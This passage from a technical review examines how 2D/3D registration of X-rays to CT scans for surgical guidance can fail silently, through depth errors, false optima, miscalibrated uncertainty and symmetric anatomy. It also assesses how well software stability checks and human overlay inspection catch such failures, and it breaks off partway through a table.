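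Chen and Kong ran an ablation that added random changes to the pretraining group by group. Leaving all of them out lowered the success rate on DeepFluoro from 84.7% to 76.2%, or about 31 more failures, and raised the 95th-percentile error from 1.58 to 2.18 mm. These results were measured after fine-tuning on the patient's scan and refinement, so the two steps did not fully make up for the weaker pretraining.

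The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because xvr's training also alters its synthetic images at random. The success of xvr is evidence that a network trained this way can start a search on real X-rays. Chen and Kong's ablation is evidence that the random changes affect how many searches end with an error below 1 mm. Both findings could be right, but "insignificant" is too strong for a surgeon who needs sub-millimetre accuracy.

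Refinement also makes the gap look smaller than it is. It corrects the network's errors as long as the starting pose is close enough, so the final success rate can stay almost the same while the network gets much worse. In the March 2025 figures, leaving out fine-tuning raised the starting error from 37.1 to 67.4 mm but lowered the success rate by only 2.5 points. Refinement could similarly hide a loss of accuracy caused by the look of real images. Chen and Kong's ablation includes only results after refinement, so we can't tell how much worse the starting poses became.

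Neither comparison measures the gap directly. Researchers could measure it by rendering a DRR at the reference pose of every real X-ray and giving both images to the same network, as Jecklin and colleagues did for the spine. If a patient-specific network were off by 30 mm on the DRRs as well, most of its error would come from the difficulty of judging a pose from one flat image. If it were off by only 5 mm on the DRRs, the main problem would be the difference in appearance between DRRs and real X-rays.

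Chen and Kong's ablation also has weaknesses. All 366 images come from six cadavers. The Ljubljana results, which rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, are hard to interpret because a single run on 20 images can only give multiples of 5%. Averaging over several runs would explain the 77.0%, but Chen and Kong don't mention doing this. Still, results improved in both datasets, which is better evidence about the gap than an argument from overall success.

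### A good match can still have the wrong depth

The pose at which the DRR best matches the X-ray can still be wrong in depth, because depth errors barely show in the image.

If the software places a pelvis 5 mm too far from the source of the Siemens C-arm, at 625 mm instead of 620 mm, a point 50 mm to the side of the central ray moves by only 0.7 mm on the detector. If the software shrinks the full image to 256 × 256 pixels, the size Chen and Kong use, this shift is little more than half a pixel. Noise, or a slight difference in how the bone's edge looks, could easily outweigh it.

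In the later version of the xvr study, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that 93.9% of the DeepFluoro images had an error below 1 mm when measured in the image, but only 40.9% did when measured in 3D. So in at least 53% of the images, the alignment was within a millimetre on the screen but not in the body.

Zewe (2026), in *New AI technique could make minimally invasive surgeries safer and more precise*, writes for MIT News that xvr matches X-rays to 3D scans with sub-millimetre precision. For the pelvis, that is true of nearly all the images if error is measured in two dimensions, but fewer than half if it is measured in three. A surgeon viewing a planned target drawn over the same X-ray may not notice a small depth error, but a robot steering a drill in three dimensions needs accurate depth. A second X-ray from another direction would help, because a shift in depth in one view is a sideways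 shift in the other.

### Two clinicians judge the alignments

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues registered 122 X-rays of 50 neurosurgery patients from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The X-rays came from sequences showing blood vessels with contrast dye, and the team used the first frame of each sequence, before subtraction, in which the skull is clearly visible.

This test used one network for all patients, pretrained on 61 head CT scans from a public collection, rather than a network trained on each patient's own scan. The network estimated a starting pose relative to a template head. The software then corrected that pose for the difference in position between the template and the patient's scan, and refined it against the real X-ray. Processing all 122 images took ten minutes, or about five seconds each.

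The images had no reference poses, so in the first version of the study a neuroradiologist and a neurointerventionalist judged the alignments by eye. Each saw some alignments that started from the network's output and others that started from the angles stored in the C-arm's image file, without knowing which were which.

| Starting pose | Neuroradiologist accepted | Neurointerventionalist accepted |
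|---|---|---|
| Network | 100% | 92.6% |
| Angles in the image file | 39.7% | 21.4% |

The blinding makes the comparison between the two starting poses convincing. The absolute rates are less informative because the readers disagreed on about nine of the network's alignments, and acceptance by eye doesn't correspond to any particular error in millimetres. An error in depth would also be hard to see, for the reason given above.

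In the later version, the team measured a median error of 1.2 mm on these images, using anatomical points that clinicians had marked as the reference. This is a better test because it gives a number, although hand-marked points contain some error. Both results are evidence that a patient-agnostic network can work on clinical images of the skull when refinement uses the patient's scan. Neither shows whether fine-tuning would have helped.

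### What the scan can't supply

Unlike a collection of other people's scans, the patient's own scan shows the exact shape of their bones, any healed fractures, and any implants from earlier operations, all in the place where they will appear on the X-ray. If the scan covers only part of the body, the training images are cut off at the same edge as the DRRs used for refinement.

The patient's own scan doesn't contain the instruments and surgical changes that come later. It also shows the patient in a single posture, whereas the thighs lie at many different angles across 178 scans. A patient-specific network may therefore rely more on thigh position than a patient-agnostic network would, though nobody seems to have tested this.

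Gopalakrishnan and colleagues write that random changes to the training images make xvr robust to shifts in the patient's position and to medical devices. They support this with example images rather than separate scores. Chen and Kong use fewer such changes during fine-tuning, and they stop covering parts of the image to avoid hiding the patient's own anatomy.

### One pose for each bone

When a joint has moved since the scan, no single pose fits the whole image. *PolyPose* (Gopalakrishnan, Dey and Golland, 2025) therefore gives each bone its own movement. It needs a scan with every bone labelled, and at least two X-rays from different directions.

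The software first finds the pose of the C-arm with xvr, using one bone visible in every image, such as the pelvis. It then searches for the rotation and shift of each bone that make DRRs of the adjusted scan match all of the X-rays at once. For a pelvis and two femurs, the search has to find 18 numbers. If every voxel in a 256 × 256 × 256 scan could move freely, it would have to find about 50 million, far too many to determine from two X-rays.

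The soft tissue between the bones also has to go somewhere. *PolyPose* moves each point x by a blend of the bones' movements:

T(x) = exp(Σₖ wₖ(x) × log Tₖ)

Tₖ is the movement of bone k. The logarithm turns each movement into six numbers that can be averaged, and the exponential turns the average back into a rotation and shift. Averaging the displacements directly could make the tissue fold over itself, whereas this blend changes smoothly from point to point. The weight of each bone is

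wₖ(x) = mₖ / (1 + dₖ(x)²)

where mₖ is the bone's share of the total bone volume and dₖ is its distance from the point. The software then scales the weights so that they add up to 1. For example, if the pelvis has three times the volume of a femur, a point 10 mm from the femur and 20 mm from the pelvis follows the femur with a weight of 57% and the pelvis with 43%.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested this on the real DeepFluoro images. For each cadaver, they estimated the movement from two X-rays about 30° apart, one showing each femur, and then checked the predicted bone outlines on the other X-rays. Nearly all methods placed the pelvis well, because they used the same C-arm poses. *PolyPose* was the most accurate on the femurs, ahead of xvr, which moves the whole body as one piece. A method that let every voxel move freely predicted broken femurs, because it could only adjust the parts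 of the bone that the two X-rays showed.

The outlines measure error in the image, so this test can't show whether the femurs were at the right depth. A second test checked the result in 3D, using repeated CT scans of patients with head and neck cancer. *PolyPose* matched both bones and soft organs better than the alternatives, but the X-rays were synthetic, so neither test measured 3D accuracy on real images.

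Two X-rays also have to show the body in the same position. A single-source C-arm takes them one after the other, so the patient must not move in between. The method could in principle move each piece of a fractured pelvis separately, like separate bones, but the DeepFluoro hips have no fractures. It can only move what is already in the scan, so it can't add a screw or remove bone.

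## How can a model be wrong without any sign of it?

An error goes unnoticed when the wrong answer has the same form as a right one and passes whatever check the software or the surgeon applies. This can happen in the network's first estimate, during refinement, or when the surgeon looks at the final overlay. Researchers have observed some of these failures on real X-rays, but the evidence for others comes from simulation or from geometry alone.

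### An answer for every image

A pose network does the same arithmetic on an image of the wrong body part as on a clean view of the pelvis, so it returns a pose for both. Developers have to build in any ability to reject an image separately.

A landmark network produces a map for each landmark, and the software usually takes the map's brightest pixel as the landmark's position. Every map has a brightest pixel. Suppose the map for the right femoral head peaks at 0.90 on one image, while on another all the values are near 0.01 and the highest is 0.013, in a corner. The software reports a pair of coordinates for both images, and you can't tell from the coordinates alone which pair is worthless. Requiring a minimum brightness would remove the second pair, but it wouldn't remove a strong peak on the left femoral head.

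The next step can make the error even harder to notice. Bier and colleagues use the landmarks to calculate directly how the CT volume projects onto the image, without calibrating the C-arm. This projection has 11 unknowns, and each landmark supplies two equations. Six landmarks give 12 equations, only one more than the unknowns, so the solution can shift to fit a misplaced landmark and still project all six close to their detected positions. Fourteen landmarks give 28 equations, and a single misplaced landmark usually stands out. The error is therefore hardest to notice in views that show only a few landmarks.

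This failure occurs on real images. On a steeply tilted view of a cadaver, the landmark network tested against xvr led to an implausible pose instead of no pose.

### Confidence fitted to synthetic images

Some systems attach an error bound to each pose. Developers calibrate these bounds by comparing them with true errors on test images and scaling them until, for example, 95% of the errors fall inside the 95% bounds. True errors are easiest to obtain on synthetic images, but those images are also easier to register than real ones.

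Xiang (2026), in *When can multi-fragment 2D/3D registration be trusted?*, tested whether error bounds calibrated on synthetic radiographs hold on real ones. The system registers each fragment of a broken pelvis and calculates an error bound from how sharply the match score changes around the estimated pose. When calibrated on synthetic DeepDRR images, the nominal 95% bounds covered the true error in only 39% of real registrations. They were much too narrow because the median error was about 0.45 mm on real images, compared with 0.15 mm on DeepDRR images. When Xiang instead calibrated on real images of other cadavers, the bounds covered the true error in 96% of the registrations that the system had not flagged as suspect.

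Xiang's system has no trained pose network, so it offers only indirect evidence about how confident neural networks are. Borghesi and colleagues recommend networks that predict a variance along with the pose, because this adds almost no computing time. Such a network, if trained on DRRs, could be overconfident on real X-rays for the same reason.

### A wrong pose that matches well

Refinement stops when no small change to the pose improves the match score. This happens at the correct pose, but usually at other poses too, called local optima. Gopalakrishnan warns that classical methods can settle on a wrong pose even when they start only a few millimetres from the correct one.

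Sometimes the search misses the correct pose, or a wrong pose scores better than the correct one. Xiang examined 56 failures on simulated fluoroscopy of fractured pelvises, in which the software had placed a bone fragment more than 5 mm from its true position. Xiang compared the score of the final pose with the best score near the true pose.

| Result of the comparison | Failures |
|---|---|
| The true pose scored clearly better | 26 |
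| The scores were about equal | 9 |
| The wrong pose scored clearly better | 21 |

A better search would help with the 26 failures in the first row but not the 21 in the last row, where even a perfect search would choose the wrong pose.

A wrong pose can score better than the correct one because the DRR and the X-ray differ even at the correct pose. A small fragment covers few pixels, so matching its true edges adds little to the score. Matching noise or the edge of a larger bone that resembles the fragment can add more. Xiang found that patterns in the noise produced such false optima for small fragments, and reduced the weight of the image evidence to suppress them.

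The search can also start at the correct pose and move away from it. Like much registration software, Xiang's software starts with shrunken, blurry images and moves on to sharper ones. In 30 of the simulated cases, Xiang started the search at the true pose, and 20% of the fragment registrations still ended more than 5 mm off, compared with 18% in normal use. The early stages had moved small fragments away from their correct positions. When Xiang ran only the sharpest stage from the true pose, 2% of registrations had large errors after three X-rays, compared with 20% in normal use.

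The shape of the score around the final pose doesn't reliably reveal these failures, because a false optimum can be as sharp as the true one. From the second X-ray on, about a third of the large errors came with an error bound of 2 mm or less.

Those results come from simulated fractures, but searches also stop at wrong poses on real X-rays. In the DeepFluoro study, the search that used only pixel intensities stopped at a wrong pose on most images, although we can't tell from the results how many of those poses would have looked right to a surgeon.

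### Depth errors that barely show

If a point is a distance x from the central ray and z from the source, a small depth error Δz moves it in the image as much as a sideways error of

(x/z) × Δz

For a point 30 mm off the central ray and 700 mm from the source, an 11 mm depth error looks like a sideways error of 30/700 × 11 = 0.47 mm. This moves the point three to four pixels on the Siemens C-arm's detector, whereas a true sideways error of 11 mm would move it about 83. A point on the central ray wouldn't move at all, whatever its depth error.

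Errors of this size occur in practice. *Toward Real-Time Alignment of 3D CT and 2D X-ray* (Facente, Billot and colleagues, 2026) introduced LXPose, a registration system for the pelvis and the blood vessels of the brain that was trained on synthetic X-rays and is fast enough to follow live video. According to Borghesi and colleagues, its 3D error of more than 11 mm lay mostly along the depth axis, which is why the error in the image could stay below 1 mm. The network can correct its own estimate repeatedly, and going from one pass to twelve reduced the error in the image from 0.98 to 0.77 mm, but that is very little evidence that the depth error also fell.

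Training on real images doesn't solve this problem. *Personalised pose estimation from single-plane moving fluoroscope images* (Vogl, Schütz and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on about 106,000 annotated fluoroscopic images of knee implants. Its median error on the test images was about 0.75 mm parallel to the detector but 25 mm in depth.

The sim-to-real gap can still add to the error. Suppose a bone 60 mm wide is centred on the central ray, 700 mm from the source. If blur or the C-arm's image processing makes each edge appear 0.5 mm further out, the DRR fits best when the software places the bone about 11.5 mm too close to the source. This figure is calculated, not measured, but it shows how a small difference in appearance could cause a large depth error.

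### What a second view can and can't fix

A second X-ray helps more with depth as the angle between the views approaches 90°. If the views are an angle θ apart, a depth error Δz in the first appears as a sideways error of about Δz × sin θ in the second. An 11 mm depth error therefore appears as about 11 mm at 90°, 5.5 mm at 30° and 1.9 mm at 10°.

Simulations support this reasoning. *3D/2D Registration of Angiograms using Silhouette-based Differentiable Rendering* (2025) reports consistently low errors when front and side views of a brain artery are combined, in either order. In Xiang's simulated fractures, 40% of fragment registrations were more than 5 mm off after one view, compared with 14% after two or more.

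The second view helps only if the C-arm's movement between the two images is known. Suppose the views are at right angles and the software places the C-arm 10 mm from its true position, along the first view's depth direction. The second view then gives a precise depth that is 10 mm wrong. If the C-arm isn't tracked, the software must also estimate this movement from the images, which leaves less information for locating the bone.

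More views don't rule out a wrong optimum either. Of the 21 failures in which the wrong pose scored better, 13 used two or three views. Views can also share an error. If the outline of a bone fragment in the CT scan is wrong, every DRR contains that mistake, and one wrong pose may fit all the views.

### Averages that hide rare large errors

An average error can make a system with occasional large errors look better than one without them. Suppose two systems each register 100 images. System A is off by 0.6 mm on 98 of them and by 25 mm on the other two. System B is off by 1.2 mm every time.

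| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 1.09 mm | 1.2 mm |
| Median error | 0.6 mm | 1.2 mm |
| Sub-millimetre success rate | 98% | 0% |
| 95th percentile | 0.6 mm | 1.2 mm |
| Largest error | 25 mm | 1.2 mm |

System A does better than System B on every measure except the last. But for a surgeon who can tolerate an error of up to 2 mm, System B is always accurate enough, while System A fails on two images in 100 without warning.

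A published mean sometimes contains a clue. Cui, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Accurate Multi-view 2D/3D Image Registration with Differentiable X-ray Rendering*, report an error of 0.79 ± 2.17 mm on DeepFluoro with two views. Errors can't be negative, so a standard deviation this large requires some big ones. For errors between 0 and M with mean m, the variance can be at most m(M − m). The largest error must therefore be at least

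M ≥ m + s²/m = 0.79 + 2.17²/0.79 ≈ 6.8 mm

where s is the standard deviation, assuming that the 2.17 mm describes the spread over individual registrations. At least one result was then more than eight times as far off as the average.

Choosing a method by its median error can increase the worst errors. *X-Ray to CT Rigid Registration Using Scene Coordinate Regression* (2023) compares two ways to estimate a starting pose from real X-rays of cadavers. One network, PoseNet, predicts the pose directly. The other predicts which point in the CT scan corresponds to each part of the image, and a search then looks for a pose that fits many of these pairs. The table gives the errors in millimetres, measured in the image.

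| Cadaver | Images | Median, PoseNet | Median, matched points | 95th percentile, PoseNet | 95th percentile, matched points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 49.11 | 8.02 | 64.23 | 55.87 |
| 2 | 24 | 27.18 | 3.32 | 43.68 | 6.48 |
| 3 | 104 | 38.97 | 11.85 | 66.06 | 162.83 |
| 4 | 24 | 38.37 | 15.52 | 57.07 | 92.34 |
| 5 | 48 | 46.60 | 9.07 | 69.06 | 21.91 |

Matching points had a much lower median error than PoseNet for every cadaver, but a far worse 95th percentile for the third and fourth. This is probably because a network that predicts the pose directly tends to stay near the poses in its training data, while a search through mostly wrong point pairs can return almost any pose. Refinement is supposed to follow, but starting 160 mm from the true pose makes it much more likely to converge on a wrong optimum.

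### Anatomy that fits in more than one place

Symmetry can make a wrong pose look plausible. If X-rays travelled in parallel lines, an image taken from behind would be the mirror image of one taken from the front. The pelvis and chest are nearly the same on the left and right, so the mirrored image looks much like the original. This probably explains why one DiffDRR run ended at a view from the wrong direction but still seemed to show two lungs. Borghesi and colleagues point out that if a structure's outline is symmetric about an axis, turning the structure by 180° about that axis gives exactly the same overlap score. For a long, nearly cylindrical bone, any rotation about its length barely changes the score.

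The Boston Globe (2008) describes the vertebrae as almost identical and little more than an inch tall. Suppose an X-ray shows only the middle of the lower back, without the sacrum or ribs that surgeons count from. If the software shifts the CT scan by one vertebra, the simulated X-ray (DRR) shows similar bones in nearly the same places, so the match score peaks at positions roughly 30 mm or more apart. A starting pose that is off by more than half this distance can lead the search to the wrong peak. On the pelvis, xvr's starting poses were typically off by more than that.

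A wider image that includes the sacrum would help catch a shift of one vertebra, but a second view might not, because the shift can look plausible from both the front and the side. The argument for this failure is based on anatomy and how the search works, not on a measured failure rate for DRR-trained models on real images.

Surgeons, however, do get the spinal level wrong with real X-rays. Borghesi and colleagues cite a survey, *The Prevalence of Wrong Level Surgery Among Spine Surgeons* (Mody, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2008), in which half of the spine surgeons who responded had operated on the wrong level at least once. The estimated rate was one in 3,110 procedures, or 3.2 per 10,000, which is within the range of 0.09 to 4.5 per 10,000 given in *The utility of preoperative computed tomography-guided screw marking in thoracic spine surgery*. According to that paper, such errors are probably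 underreported because surgeons don't routinely take control images afterwards.

A second survey, *A Survey-Based Study of Wrong-Level Lumbar Spine Surgery* (Groff, Heller and colleagues, 2013), gave a similar result for the lower back. It received 569 responses to 1,045 requests, and 47% of the surgeons who answered had operated on the wrong level at least once. Healio's *Many factors can lead to wrong-level spinal surgery, but most are preventable* (2014) describes a smaller survey in which 68% had exposed or operated on the wrong level. Only 173 of more than 2,300 surgeons replied, so that percentage may not represent the profession. Imaging did not always prevent the error. Among the surgeons in this survey who had made it, 56% reported using plain X-rays to find the level during the failed procedure and 44% reported using fluoroscopy.

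These surveys describe human errors, and a model that labels the vertebrae correctly could prevent some of them. But a model that is one level off would put a neat label on the wrong bone, and a surgeon who trusted it might not count again. In the survey by Groff and colleagues, surgeons who had operated on the wrong level or side discovered the mistake during the operation in 68% of cases, but a day or more later in 27%.

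## Can the error be caught during the operation?

Software or a person can catch some wrong poses before the surgeon drills, but the checks researchers have tested also miss many. The most informative software check so far is to take another X-ray and test whether the estimated pose changes. People who judge an overlay by eye do better than chance, but not reliably enough to be the only safeguard.

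Most published registration methods include no check of the result. In 2021, Unberath and colleagues found that only four of 48 learning-based registration studies dealt with verification, and none of the 41 methods that Borghesi and colleagues later reviewed estimates uncertainty for individual cases. The checks in those four studies sorted registrations into two or three classes, such as correct, poor and incorrect. Unberath and colleagues warn that a result classed as "correct" can still contain a small error that matters to the patient. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one automatic check failed in more than 6% of cases even in the application its developers had built it for.

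### Uncertainty estimates from the network

The simplest check is a confidence threshold, such as a minimum brightness for the peaks in a landmark network's maps. This check can't catch a strong peak on the wrong bone. The threshold may also need to change for real X-rays, because noise and image processing can make the peaks fainter even where the network has found the right point.

A network can also predict how far off each of its answers is likely to be. Arrabi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Automated C-Arm Positioning via Conformal Landmark Localization*, built such a network to move a C-arm to the right part of the body. From one X-ray taken anywhere over the upper body, it predicts how far the machine has to shift to reach each of 14 landmarks, such as the skull or the left wrist. For each direction, it outputs a shift and a variance σ². Training minimizes

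½ × Σ (β × log σ² + error² / σ²)

where the sum runs over the three directions and β is a constant. Suppose β is 1 and the shift is off by 10 mm in one direction. That direction adds 13.2 to the loss if σ is 2 mm, 2.8 if σ is 10 mm, and 3.9 if σ is 50 mm. Training therefore penalizes both false confidence and needless caution, and σ settles near the typical error on similar training images. But those images are DRRs, and nothing in the training ties σ to the size of the errors on real X-rays.

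The predicted variance covers uncertainty that comes from the data, such as anatomy that varies between people. A second kind of uncertainty comes from the network itself, where it has had too little training data to settle on an answer. Arrabi and colleagues estimate this with Monte Carlo dropout. They run each image through the network 20 times, switching off a different random 30% or so of certain units each time. The average of the 20 outputs is the answer, and their variance is added to the predicted one:

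σ²_total = σ²_data + σ²_network

An ensemble works on the same principle but uses several separately trained networks, which takes more computation. Arrabi and colleagues describe ensembles but didn't test them.

Dropout and ensembles both measure disagreement between predictions. Separately trained networks tend to give different answers where the training data don't determine the answer, so the spread is a useful warning. But if all the networks have learned the same error, such as judging pelvic tilt from the thighs, the spread won't reveal it.

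### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a bound on new errors that holds with a chosen probability. The past errors come from a calibration set, a group of labelled images that the model hasn't trained on. Suppose a developer runs a model on 99 calibration images and the 90th smallest error is 60 mm. The developer then draws a sphere with a radius of 60 mm around each new prediction. If a new image comes from the same pool as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The error therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true position lies inside the sphere.

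This argument holds however the model works, but it requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the statistics. A set of DRRs and a real X-ray don't meet this condition. If every error doubled on real images, the 60 mm sphere would contain only the share of errors that were below 30 mm during calibration.

Arrabi and colleagues adapt the size of the sphere to each image. For each landmark, they divide every calibration error by the total variance for that image and take the 90th percentile of these ratios, Q. The radius for a new image is σ²_total × Q, so doubling the variance doubles the radius.

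They rendered 266,240 DeepDRR images from 260 CT scans and used 182 of the scans for training, 39 for calibration and 39 for testing. With their best network, the spheres meant to contain 90% of the true positions contained 90.2%, and those meant to contain 95% contained 95.0%. The average hides some variation between landmarks:

| Landmark | Mean error | True positions inside the 90% sphere |
|---|---|---|
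| Skull | 29.3 mm | 89.6% |
| Carina (where the windpipe divides) | 34.5 mm | 83.1% |
| Right shoulder blade | 38.7 mm | 86.1% |
| Right elbow | 45.9 mm | 94.6% |
| Left wrist | 63.1 mm | 92.5% |

Arrabi and colleagues suspect that the bounds for the carina are overconfident and leave the cause to later work. The small number of patients may contribute, since the almost 40,000 calibration images come from only 39 people, and all images of one person share the same anatomy and hand-placed landmarks.

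A valid bound can also be too wide to be useful. The average error over all landmarks was 38.6 mm, so many of the spheres have to be centimetres across. Bounds that wide may be good enough for bringing a C-arm to the right region, where the operator can correct its position, but not for steering a drill.

Arrabi and colleagues calibrated and tested their conformal bounds only on synthetic images, and they describe validation on real X-rays as an important next step. If the errors are larger on real images, the bounds will cover fewer cases than they should. This happened with Xiang's 95% bounds, which were calibrated on DeepDRR images and covered only 39% of real registrations.

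Calibration on real images works much better, but it needs enough patients. When Xiang left out each DeepFluoro cadaver in turn, the calibration factor ranged from 3.76 to 9.39. The width of a bound grows roughly with the square root of the factor, so the choice of cadavers could make the bound for the same registration about 1.6 times as wide. Coverage on the left-out cadaver ranged from 86% to 100%.

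### Images unlike the training data

Another kind of check examines the image before anyone relies on the pose. A common design records the network's internal features for its training images, then measures how far a new image's features are from them. If the image shows the wrong body part, its features should be far from those of the training images, and the software can refuse to give a pose.

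Every real X-ray is somewhat unfamiliar to a model trained on DRRs, so a detector of unfamiliar images might reject ordinary X-rays if its threshold was set on DRRs. If developers relax the threshold until ordinary X-rays pass, an image with an unfamiliar implant may pass too. Developers need real images to set the threshold, including some that the detector should reject.

Familiar images can also lead to wrong poses, such as a shift by one vertebra on a clear X-ray of the lower back.

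### Does the pose hold when a view is added?

Xiang's study of fractured pelvises gives the most detailed evidence on catching wrong poses during an operation. After every X-ray, the software registers all fragments to all images taken so far and calculates a 95% error bound for each fragment. It then either stops and certifies that every fragment is within 2 mm of its true position, or indicates that another view is needed.

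The system has no trained network, but its results matter for learned systems because DiffPose and xvr refine their poses with a similar search. That search can settle on a wrong pose even when a network supplies the starting guess. The failure rates may differ in learned systems. Xiang's fragments are often much smaller than a whole pelvis and so harder to place, but the search for them starts much closer to the true pose than xvr's networks usually get. Chen and Kong use a learned match score, which may have different false optima.

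For the main test, Xiang took 60 CT scans of real pelvic fractures, rotated each fragment by up to 10°, shifted it by up to 15 mm, and simulated the X-rays. These images were too easy to register at first, so Xiang added noise with the same pattern as the mismatch between DRRs and real DeepFluoro images. This raised the median error for large fragments to the level seen on real images.

The error bound comes from the shape of the match score around the final pose. In one dimension, the mismatch between the DRR and the X-ray forms a valley, and the search stops at its lowest point. Noise tilts the valley and moves that point by about g/H, where g is the slope that the noise adds and H is how sharply the valley curves. If g varies from image to image with variance V, the variance of the error is

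V / H²

A sharply curved valley therefore means a small error. Xiang's software does this calculation for all six numbers of every fragment together and includes an assumption about how far fragments usually move. It also multiplies V by a calibration factor derived from 30 other patients, which was 2.41 for the simulated images. The software then draws 2,000 poses from the resulting distribution and uses the 95th percentile of their mTREs as the bound.

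The bounds held for 91% of the fragments that were within 5 mm of their true position. But from the second view on, 14% of fragment registrations were more than 5 mm off, and 32% of these had a bound of 2 mm or less, because the valley around a wrong pose can be as sharp as the one around the correct pose. Better calibration can't fix this, because covering a fragment that is 10 mm off but has a bound of 1 mm would mean making every bound ten times as wide, including those for correctly registered fragments.

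Xiang added two flags for such cases. One marks a fragment as implausible if it has moved much further from its position in the CT scan than fragments usually do. The other marks it as ambiguous if the search has found a second pose, at least 2 mm away, that fits nearly as well. Together they caught 41% of the errors above 5 mm and raised a false alarm on 2% of the other registrations.

The stability check measures how far each fragment's estimated pose moves when the software adds the next X-ray. A correct pose should move only slightly, but a wrong pose that happened to fit the earlier images will usually not fit the new one. The check fails if any fragment's pose moves by more than its own error bound. In one case, the bound for the worst fragment fell to 1.93 mm after the third X-ray, which was low enough to stop. But one fragment had moved 2.29 mm, more than its own bound of 1.73 mm,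 so the check failed and the software required a fourth X-ray. After that X-ray, the software certified the case, and the largest true error was 0.67 mm.

Xiang compared stopping rules by running the 60 cases with ten ways of choosing the next view. One of these was random choice, which was repeated five times, making 840 runs in total. A stop is false if at least one fragment is actually more than 2 mm off.

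| Rule for stopping within five X-rays | Correct stops | False stops | No stop | False share of stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound below 2 mm and no flags | 362 | 106 | 372 | 23% |
| The same, but never before the third X-ray | 369 | 99 | 372 | 21% |
| The same, met twice in a row | 294 | 31 | 515 | 10% |
| The same, plus the stability check | 345 | 23 | 472 | 6% |

The stability check removed most of the false stops and few of the correct ones. The second row is strong evidence that the improvement came from comparing poses and not just from waiting longer. Of the 106 false stops under the first rule, 78 were serious, with errors of more than 5 mm. The stability check left 15 of these.

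With the stability check, 56% of runs ended without a certificate, and so without an answer, compared with 44% under the first rule. The check also raises many false alarms early on. At the second X-ray, it flagged about 69% of the fragments whose estimates weren't seriously wrong, because the first image gave little information about depth and the estimated positions still had to change. From the third X-ray on, it flagged 11% of them.

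Xiang also compared the signals themselves by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct registration. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | All fragments | Fragments with a bound of 2 mm or less |
|---|---|---|
| Movement when a view is added | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Competing pose that fits nearly as well | 0.85 | 0.88 |
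| Error bound | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Disagreement between two starting points | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Poor match between the DRR and the X-ray | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The second column matters more for silent failures because it covers the fragments that the error bound alone would pass. The match between the DRR and the X-ray was the weakest signal over all fragments, even though people rely on it when they look at an overlay. Checking for disagreement between two starting points is similar to using an ensemble, since the software solves the same problem twice and compares the answers. This check is useful but weaker than a new view, probably because both searches can end at the same wrong pose.

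These figures probably somewhat overstate how well the stability check would work in new patients. Xiang defined the check before the test but decided to prefer it, and compared it with most of the alternatives, after seeing the results. The 840 runs also come from only 60 patients. For the view-planning method Xiang proposes, one of the 29 stops was false (3.4%, 95% confidence interval 0.1% to 17.8%).

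The main test also assumed that the system had the exact C-arm position for every image. In a smaller test, where each position was uncertain by about 1° and 10 mm per axis, the proposed planner with the stability check certified only five of 15 cases within five X-rays. None of those five certifications was false, but with only a third of cases certified, the surgeon would often have to work without the system.

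Speed is another obstacle. The software took a median of 67 seconds to register the images after each shot on a consumer graphics card. One study that Xiang cites reports a median of 132 shots per iliosacral screw, so the system would have to check a few chosen views rather than every exposure.

### Errors that every view shares

Adding a view exposes an error only if the new image contradicts the old pose. To test what happens when it doesn't, Xiang shifted the fragment boundaries in the CT segmentation by about 2 mm, so every DRR contained the same mistake while the simulated X-rays showed the true fragments.

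With the stability check, 21% of stops were false (6 of 28), compared with 10% (3 of 31) for the same 15 cases with a correct segmentation. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, but the sizes of the errors changed as one would expect. Four of the six false stops were off by 2 to 5 mm, whereas all three with the correct segmentation were off by more than 5 mm. A shared mistake can shift the best pose slightly in every view, so the estimate stays in place and passes the check. The error bound keeps shrinking because each added image reduces the effect of noise but not the shared error.

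Parts of the sim-to-real gap, such as a wrong source-to-detector distance or a screw missing from the CT scan, could have the same effect. Xiang added noise that was independent from one view to the next, which is the easier case for the stability check. Xiang lists lasting errors from anatomy, instruments and C-arm geometry as untested.

### Five real pelvises

On real images, Xiang's system never falsely certified a registration as within 2 mm. Xiang tested it on five of the DeepFluoro cadavers, with four starting poses for each pelvis, and treated the left and right halves of the pelvis as separate fragments. The pelvises were intact, so the true movement between the halves was zero, which gave an exact reference.

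This is encouraging, but there were too few failures to show how well the check catches them. Half a pelvis is a large object, and it was usually within 2 mm after the first or second image. The four runs on each pelvis also used the same anatomy and images. Even if we count the five pelvises as independent successes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 45%.

Large errors do occur on real images. While calibrating the system, Xiang found three registrations that placed half a pelvis 35 to 63 mm from its true position. A more thorough search, with four starting points and a grid of shifts, corrected all three. Xiang also ran one simulated case on two types of graphics card, and individual results differed by up to 17.7 mm because rounding differences led to different optima for some fragments.

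### What people see in an overlay

The usual alternative to a software check is to draw the registered anatomy over the X-ray and ask a person whether it fits. In *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery* (2023), Sue Min Cho, Grupp and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested how well people do this by showing 22 participants registrations of 12 pelvic images with three kinds of display. Accuracy depended on the display but was only about 65% at best. The 2026 mini-review by Cho and colleagues reports a similar result for robotic spine surgery, where people could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance but not well enough for reliable checking.

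In *Misjudging the Machine* (2024), Cho, Taylor and Unberath tracked participants' eyes while they assessed registrations. Those whose eyes rested on more points, and for longer, made smaller errors of judgment, and the link with the number of points was statistically significant (p = 0.016). A system could track users' eyes and warn when someone has approved an overlay after too brief a look. But the finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making people look longer would improve their judgment.

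Higher stakes might also make people more careful than they are at a desk. *Feeling the Stakes*, by Cho, Wu and colleagues, tested this by having university volunteers judge registrations of a single vertebra in either an office or a mock operating room. In the mock operating room, a robot moved a needle into a draped model whenever the participant accepted a registration. The analysis covered nine people in each group, each judging six cases.

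| | Mock operating room | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 73% | 70% |
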